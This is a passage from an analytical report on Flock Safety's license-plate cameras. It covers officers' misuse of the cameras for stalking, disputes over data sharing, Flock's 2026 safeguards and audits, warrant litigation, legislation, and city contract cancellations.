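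The affidavit deserves more weight than the later statements because a detective on the case swore to it, and it makes the sheriff's office look bad. Some deputies may also have worried about the woman's health, but police looking only for a missing person would have no reason to open a death investigation or ask about charging her.

Flock's chief executive, Langley, continued to dispute the story after the affidavit became public. In August 2026 he told police and government officials in Ohio that 404 Media's report was "entirely false", arguing that the woman could not have been under investigation for an abortion because having one was legal in Texas. Stanley had described the self-administered abortion as illegal there. Langley's argument fails either way, because deputies can investigate something that turns out not to be a crime, and these deputies had asked prosecutors whether the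 abortion was a crime.

### Who controls the data

Flock answers complaints about data sharing by saying that its customers own their data and decide who may see it. According to Wichita's Flock-hosted *Transparency Portal*, the police department owns the data and nobody sells it to third parties. Customers do have some control, since Evanston and Richmond both cut off access after discovering a problem. But Stanley argued in 2025 that a town has little control over its records once it shares them nationally, because any agency with access can give them to ICE or to officials investigating abortions.

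Critics also cite the company's contracts. The ACLU obtained agreements from Greensboro, North Carolina, and other places, and found that the default terms gave Flock a "worldwide" license to use its customers' plate data. The group warned that the data could help authoritarian governments find refugees and political opponents living in the United States. This is possible under the license, but the ACLU gave no example of it happening. "Worldwide" describes where Flock may use the data, but what Flock may use it for and who may receive it matter more to a driver.

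The ACLU's *Tracking ALPR Cameras* lists an October 2025 warning that Flock could share driver data even after a police department opted out, and an April 2026 warning to cities about changes in Flock's legal terms.

A city may own its records, but Flock owns the cameras. Officials in Littleton, Massachusetts, alleged that Flock switched five cameras back on without telling the town, which had temporarily disabled them. Verona, Wisconsin, voted not to renew its contract, and officials asked to take the cameras down themselves. Flock objected, so the city covered them with trash bags. Flock said those cameras had not been operating. Residents could not have checked that by looking at them, which is one reason the company's truthfulness matters.

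Several local governments have questioned Flock. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, rescinded its contract in April 2026 after the council found that Flock's representatives had made "false statements" about its products. That month, 404 Media reported that Flock staff had demonstrated the company's products with live video from a Jewish community center in Dunwoody, Georgia, including a children's gymnastics room and a pool. Langley apologized for "poor judgment", but the company denied that its employees had acted inappropriately.

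West Virginia's lawmakers pressed Flock the longest. Culvyhouse (2026), in *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions*, reports that they sent written questions about digital security, accuracy and data sharing after the August hearing, and that Flock sidestepped most of them. Republican committee members then called the company back. McElhinny (2026), in *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again*, reports that Haley acknowledged several lawmakers had found the earlier answers "unsatisfactory" but was confident that his colleague had been honest. Haley thought Flock had about ten or eleven customers in the state but did not know how many cameras.

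At the same hearing, according to the Gazette-Mail, Haley withdrew a statement that Dunwoody was the only city whose camera feeds Flock staff could view under a development partnership. He acknowledged that there were others but did not name them. The ACLU accuses Flock of lying repeatedly. A wrong answer is not necessarily a lie, and Haley's vagueness about customer numbers may have been due to poor preparation. But the errors about federal and staff access both made the system sound more private than it was.

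### Searches by race, clothing and apparent politics

Stanley predicted in 2022 that police would be able to search for every car with a particular political bumper sticker, and that the technology might later extend to T-shirts and tattoos. According to search records, officers have since used FreeForm to look for traits such as tattoos and apparent politics, which is close to what he predicted.

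Not all of these searches are suspicious. A robbery victim may remember only the thief's race, height and red jacket, and police have long worked from such descriptions. Searching for someone by apparent politics is much harder to justify, although a witness might mention a campaign sticker to help identify a car. The records show that officers made these searches, but not whether they had a good reason for each one. By contrast, Wichita's portal in October 2024 listed people, gender and race among the things its system did not detect.

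The ACLU also expects plate readers to disproportionately affect Black drivers and other groups that police already stop more often. The Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting found that half of the 177 criminal citations linked to plate readers in Louisville in 2025 went to Black people, who make up about a quarter of the city's population. This is consistent with the ACLU's concern, but the figures cannot separate the effect of camera placement from that of officers' decisions about whom to cite.

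### Officers who tracked people they knew

The best-documented abuse is by officers who used the cameras to follow partners, former partners and romantic rivals. The Institute for Justice compiles such cases from news reports and public records. *US Police Are Using AI Surveillance Cameras to Stalk Partners and Exes* (Hymer, 2026) reports that the institute had found 18 by mid-June 2026, and *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) gives its count as 28 by the end of July. The institute has since expanded the list to about 90 cases, with entries up to November. Many are still allegations, though nearly all the officers faced criminal charges and lost their jobs.

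In one of the earlier cases, Lee Nygaard, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock 228 times in about four months to track his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend, and followed them out of town in his police vehicle, according to a Wichita Eagle report cited by the blog rturner229 (2026). *Police Keep Using Flock Cameras to Stalk Their Exes* (Barrientos) reports that 164 of the searches were for the woman's car. Nygaard resigned.

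There had been an earlier case in the Wichita area. In April 2023, a lieutenant in nearby Kechi pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking after using Flock to monitor his estranged wife, the Sedgwick County District Attorney (2023) announced.

Victims may not know how an officer is finding them. Marci Bakely, whose ex-boyfriend was a police chief in suburban Atlanta, told the Washington Post that he would text her about her trips to the grocery store or the doctor, sometimes within minutes. She put up three cameras at home and swept the walls with a hidden-camera detector, according to the article, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

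Most cases came to light because victims complained, often as part of a wider stalking report, and internal investigations first uncovered only a few. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly searched for a woman he was dating and her ex nearly 180 times in two months. The two found out by entering their plate numbers on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that collects the audit logs some governments publish. Journalists uncovered other cases from unusual patterns in the logs. Internal audits uncovered some of the newer cases. An audit in Little Rock, for example, found 28 searches for an officer's ex-girlfriend in ten days.

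The list is therefore a minimum. Estimating how common the abuse is would also require knowing how many officers have access and what share of the abuse is detected. The count rose from 28 to about 90 in four months, but many of the added cases date from 2024 and 2025 and were discovered once reporters and departments started looking, so the increase does not mean that stalking tripled in that time.

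Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents of all kinds in the institute's wider database in August 2026 (Jarrett, 2026, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*). That is a third of the incidents, though the state has only about 3% of the US population. Georgia officers may abuse the system more, but prosecutors there also charge misuse of plate readers as a crime in itself, so cases there are more likely to become public.

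The list also cannot show that Flock is worse than its competitors. All but six of the roughly 90 entries name Flock's cameras, but Flock is the largest supplier, and some of its customers publish their search logs, which makes abuse easier to find. Officers misused police databases long before Flock existed.

The cases show that an officer can misuse the system for a long time without anyone stopping him, contrary to a16z's claim that its protections rule out privacy violations. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches for an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. In Shively, Kentucky, police say an officer made 2,048 searches for two vehicles registered to his child's mother, who had an order of protection against him. His department's policy required an audit of searches every 90 days, but WDRB reported that the department had not followed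 it. The police chief, Andre Bottoms, still called Flock very effective and asked the public not to judge the department by one officer, according to KQ2.

Quieter abuse would be much harder to spot, because officers often give reasons for their searches that nobody can check. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that officers in Norfolk, Virginia, entered just "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason, and nobody noticed.

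Langley said in August 2026 that Flock "knew this was a risk nine years ago", when it started, and that it built audit logs for that reason. The logs record how often an officer searched for a plate, which has helped to prove cases. But they protect people only if someone reads them. Until August 2026 Flock left its tool for flagging suspicious searches optional, and only about a third of its police customers used it.

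## Whether company safeguards are enough, or courts and legislatures must set limits

On August 13, 2026, after a summer of reports about officers stalking people they knew, Flock announced stricter rules for searching its records. The company says such rules can prevent abuse while police keep the benefits of the cameras. The ACLU objects to the data collection itself, which it considers the harm. In September, Marlow of the ACLU told the Senate subcommittee that the best protection would be to ban plate readers altogether. The group's position was less strict in 2023, when it accepted them for checking hotlists.

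### Flock's August 2026 changes

Flock now recommends that police keep scans for seven days instead of 30. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, wrote that existing customers would keep their current, "democratically approved" periods, so the new default applies only to new customers. In departments that adopt it, the shorter period prevents an officer from reconstructing a month of someone's trips from one search. It does little to stop a stalker, who mostly wants to know where someone is now. The police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched nearly twice a day for four months, and he could still have seen every recent sighting under a seven-day limit.

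Langley justified the seven days with an analysis in which over 90% of searches without a full plate took place within a week. That figure leaves out searches for a full plate, which reveal the most about a single driver. Staff in Fort Collins, Colorado, reviewed a month of their department's searches in spring 2026. The City of Fort Collins' *City Council Agenda Item Summary* reports that 51% of the searches came in the first seven days of an investigation and 38.7% between days 22 and 30, because detectives often work on crimes that are already weeks old. Departments like that one have a reason to stay at 30 days.

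For slower cases, Flock added Evidence Mode, which preserves chosen records past the deletion deadline. The ACLU (2026), which recommends a 48-hour limit, said the shorter default might be "a step in the right direction". It warned, however, that Evidence Mode could undo the change. Flock had said that when a search is tied to a case number, "that data is preserved". The exception is small if this covers only the sightings a detective selects as evidence, but if it covers everything a search returns, police could preserve records of every car that matched a description, since Flock is also requiring a case code for each search. Langley's phrase "specific ALPR data" suggests the narrower reading.

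The case codes become mandatory by the end of 2026, after more than a year as an option. Officers can skip them in an emergency, but Flock will flag the search for an administrator to review. The rule should discourage idle curiosity. The ACLU replies that officers easily got around earlier requirements of this kind, typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" to get results after Flock began blocking impermissible search terms in June 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because an auditor can look up a case number. But somebody has to check the numbers, and an officer can enter the number of a genuine case. A detective in Sumter County, Florida, falsified records to search for her husband's ex-wife.

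Cities can also now limit the offenses for which other agencies may search their cameras. A city could allow searches for stolen cars and missing people and block those for immigration enforcement. Officers already had to choose an offense type from a menu for every search, under a rule dating from December 2025 that Colwell described in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The new limits would stop an agency that openly declares an immigration search, but not an officer who picks a different offense or who runs a permitted search and passes the result to ICE. The ACLU says the menu simply gives police a list of acceptable answers. The Texas deputies who looked for the woman after her abortion had opened a "death investigation", which many cities would presumably allow.

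Flock aimed its last two changes at repeated abuse. Audit Assistance, a tool introduced in April 2026, flags unusual activity such as many searches for the same car or searches outside working hours. Every police customer must turn it on by the end of the year. Flock will also suspend a user whose searches meet its criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator reviews them. If this works, it should stop someone like the officer in Lufkin, Texas, long before he reaches 10,000 searches, but it would probably miss an officer who looks up an ex-partner every other week.

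The administrator who reviews a department's Flock searches works for that department. This is a weak check when the suspect runs the department. Those accused of using Flock to track someone they knew include police chiefs in Kansas and Georgia and a sheriff in Idaho.

### Whether audits catch abuse

Langley wrote that reviews prompted by Audit Assistance had been associated with the arrests of several officers. The ACLU answered that nobody can judge the tool from its successes alone. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, Flock cannot say whether its audits catch 95% of them or 5%. The group wants an independent evaluation, a reasonable request given how Flock measures its other safeguards. In his announcement, Langley also cites fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, which excludes unreported errors. Police in Roseville found about a thousand false alerts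 when they checked two years of their own alerts.

A senior investigator at the sheriff's office in Albany, New York, searched for her ex-girlfriend's plate almost 3,000 times, and it took an outside tip to start an investigation. If the office was using Audit Assistance, the tool failed to flag an obvious pattern. If it wasn't, the case supports Flock's decision to make the tool compulsory, but also suggests the company was wrong to leave such checks to its customers for years.

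Two cases in Georgia show what audits can find. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that the Hall County sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, then linked some of those to homicide cases, stolen vehicles and arrest orders. An automatic lockout could interrupt real investigations, and a department annoyed by the interruptions may start approving flagged searches without much thought. At the University of Georgia, police found 85 unauthorized searches by an IT employee, some of them about a hit-and-run involving his wife. He had the kind of administrative access that Flock's reviews depend on.

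Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice (2026), said the institute's Norfolk lawsuit had shown that audits cannot work when the people responsible for them are understaffed. Auditing can also be turned off, as a Flock employee did when creating a user account in September 2025, according to public records from Dunwoody, Georgia. When West Virginia lawmakers asked about this in November 2026, Flock's chief legal officer declined to explain it, saying he would be speculating.

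Residents could check some searches if departments published them. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, examined the 1,517 agencies with data on Flock's public transparency portals in November. Over 90% gave their number of cameras, monthly searches and retention period, but only 66% gave information about data sharing and only half gave any data on individual searches. Flock already had 4,800 police agencies as customers in March 2025, so at most about one in six publishes the kind of record that exposed the officer in Milwaukee. Agencies that choose to publish are also probably more careful than average.

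### Whether police need a warrant

EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) argues more generally that companies should not decide how much privacy people deserve. The Institute for Justice noted that Flock's proposals did not contain the word "warrant", and it has asked the courts to require warrants.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant for a search, and to get one they must show a judge probable cause, meaning solid grounds to expect evidence of a crime. An officer who watches a car go by on a public road is not conducting a search. The dispute is over whether an officer who looks through weeks of stored scans from many cameras is conducting one.

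In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search by putting a GPS tracker on a car. It later held that police also conduct a search when they obtain phone companies' location records (*Carpenter v. United States*, 2018) or Google's Location History (*Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). Critics of Flock say that stored plate scans reveal movements in much the same way. Cities answer that cameras record a car only when it drives past, unlike phones, which reveal their location all day.

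Judges in Norfolk, Virginia, have ruled both ways on the city's Flock cameras. In June 2024 a state judge compared the database of the city's 172 cameras to a tracking device and ruled that prosecutors could not use its location data without a warrant. The decision came from a trial court, so it did not bind other judges. That October the Institute for Justice sued the city in federal court on behalf of two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington. The US government filed a statement supporting Norfolk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026).

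Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk’s License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026) reports that he found the cameras did not capture the whole of the plaintiffs' movements, but said plate readers could violate the Constitution "someday". On that reasoning, a lawful network could become unlawful as it adds cameras, which is a problem for Flock because its investors value its growth. The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit and filed their opening brief in April. The ACLU and EFF filed a brief supporting them, and the institute still listed the case as active in August.

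In November 2025, the EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose, California, under the state constitution on behalf of two nonprofits, seeking to stop police from searching license plate records without a warrant. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *SIREN v. City of San Jose*, the city had nearly 500 cameras and kept the records for a year, and most people there have to drive. In March 2026 the council cut that to 30 days and banned cameras near abortion clinics and places of worship, according to CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group whose California branch is one of the plaintiffs. The city argued that its license plate readers were ordinary surveillance cameras, and the judge dismissed the suit in early October. Three residents have brought a separate federal case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose* lists as ongoing.

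The day before that dismissal, critics won their most important ruling, from a federal judge in Oklahoma. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes how a Tulsa County deputy searched Flock's records for a car only because it had California plates. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he had seen no violation. Flock returned a month of records, with more than 50 sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill, relying on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant.

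In November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected her reasoning in a case about a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score Fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis thought the database offered only "a snapshot" of a car at a particular moment and refused to speculate about what Flock might become able to do.

Lewis has a point about quantity, since the phone records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 location points a day and the Oklahoma deputy got fewer than two. But 50 sightings are much more than a snapshot, and even a few a week could reveal where someone worships or sees a doctor. The Supreme Court has not said how many sightings amount to a Fourth Amendment search.

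A Flock spokesman said Hill's decision went against "the overwhelming weight of authority", and Reason, which is sympathetic to the critics, agrees that such challenges have almost always failed. Tokson (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent state and federal cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. His side has some good arguments, but few courts have ruled in its favor so far.

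A warrant requirement would have stopped the Oklahoma deputy, who had nothing to show a judge. It would also have made the stalking cases much riskier for the officers, since they would have had to invent a crime under oath. It would not reduce the number of scans that cameras collect.

### State and federal legislation

Legislatures can limit collection directly, and some states have begun to act. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that Missouri's Republican governor, Mike Kehoe, issued an executive order in late September requiring officers to state a "legitimate purpose" and agencies to audit searches every month. Police must also delete scans within 30 days unless they relate to an active investigation. That limit is no stricter than Flock's old default, but departments must follow it, whereas they can ignore the company's seven-day recommendation. Kehoe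 calls the cameras "incredibly effective" and wants lawmakers to add serious penalties for misuse.

Wyoming lawmakers were considering a much stricter bill at the same time. It would let cameras record only the plate, so police could no longer search for a car by a dent or a bumper sticker, and it would require deletion within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an investigation or a violation. The bill resembles the New Hampshire law that the ACLU favors.

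As of August, 13 states required audits and eight made misuse of plate readers a crime in itself, according to the Washington Post. California was not among the eight. In San Jose, police say an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. The department fired him, but he faced no criminal charge, partly because the state's law on unauthorized searches does not cover plate data. Laws also need to be enforced, and the Institute for Justice pointed to a news report that agencies across Virginia were not following that state's rules.

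In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced the Ban Flock Act in October 2026. It would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers, block federal funding for state and local governments that use them, and let people sue if federal use of the readers violates their rights. Despite its name, the bill would not ban Flock or its products, and locally funded programs could continue to record everyone who drives past their cameras. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed a rival bill, the Stop Flock Abuse Act, which would regulate the cameras more tightly. Flock spent $840,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, and about $1 million more on lobbying in 34 states from January 2025 to July 2026.

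### Canceled contracts and job cuts

Many local governments have acted without waiting for new laws. By one count, at least 214 cities and counties have ended their relationships with Flock, 90 of them in a single month. The Institute for Justice (2026) listed 284 local governments that had canceled plate-reader contracts between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. Its list covers every brand, though all of the October entries are for Flock, and it leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched suppliers.

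The backlash crosses party lines. Lago Vista, a Texas town that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to leave Flock, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Most places on the institute's list cited privacy or public trust, a few mentioned cost, and Greenport, New York, acted after vandalism. Cameras have been vandalized in at least 36 states. State decisions also led some cities to stop using the cameras. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding them, and two Florida cities canceled after the state barred cameras from its roadsides.

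The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the tool had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using it. That reason should worry investors more, because it reverses a16z's network effect. Each city that leaves gives the remaining customers fewer records to search.

Flock says new partnerships with cities outnumber non-renewals by ten to one. If that ratio covered all 214 departures, the company would have gained more than 2,000 communities, about a third of its July total, in a year when it grew more slowly than expected. The ratio is easier to believe if "non-renewals" means only contracts that ran out. Of the 30 departures on the institute's list for October, 21 were early terminations, which that definition would exclude.

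Some cities have changed suppliers instead of giving up plate readers. Denver and Longmont, Colorado, signed with Flock's competitors, and Axon's chief executive told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch to his company, according to WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. The ACLU objects that a new brand does not guarantee better protection. Switching can settle complaints about Flock's honesty, but the new cameras still record everyone. Officials in Englewood, Colorado, seem to have shared that concern, since they canceled their Flock contract and also rejected Axon's cameras.

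In October, Langley disputed that the opposition was genuine. He called protesters across the country "not organic" and claimed that social media posts about Flock had fallen 95% in three months, partly because a Russian data center had been bombed and partly because "somebody" had stopped paying for the posts. The councils and sheriffs who canceled that month mostly cited their own residents, and cancellations continued after the decline he claimed, although some of the online posts may well have been paid for.

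Flock had around 1,600 employees before October, when voluntary buyouts reduced its staff by 18%, according to Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*. On December 2 it cut another 391 jobs. Langley and his co-founder Paige Todd told the remaining employees that some of the year's problems were "industry-wide" and some "specific to Flock". The company did not name police misuse as a cause of the layoffs, but it promised a new product within weeks to protect the plate readers from abuse, without saying how it would work.
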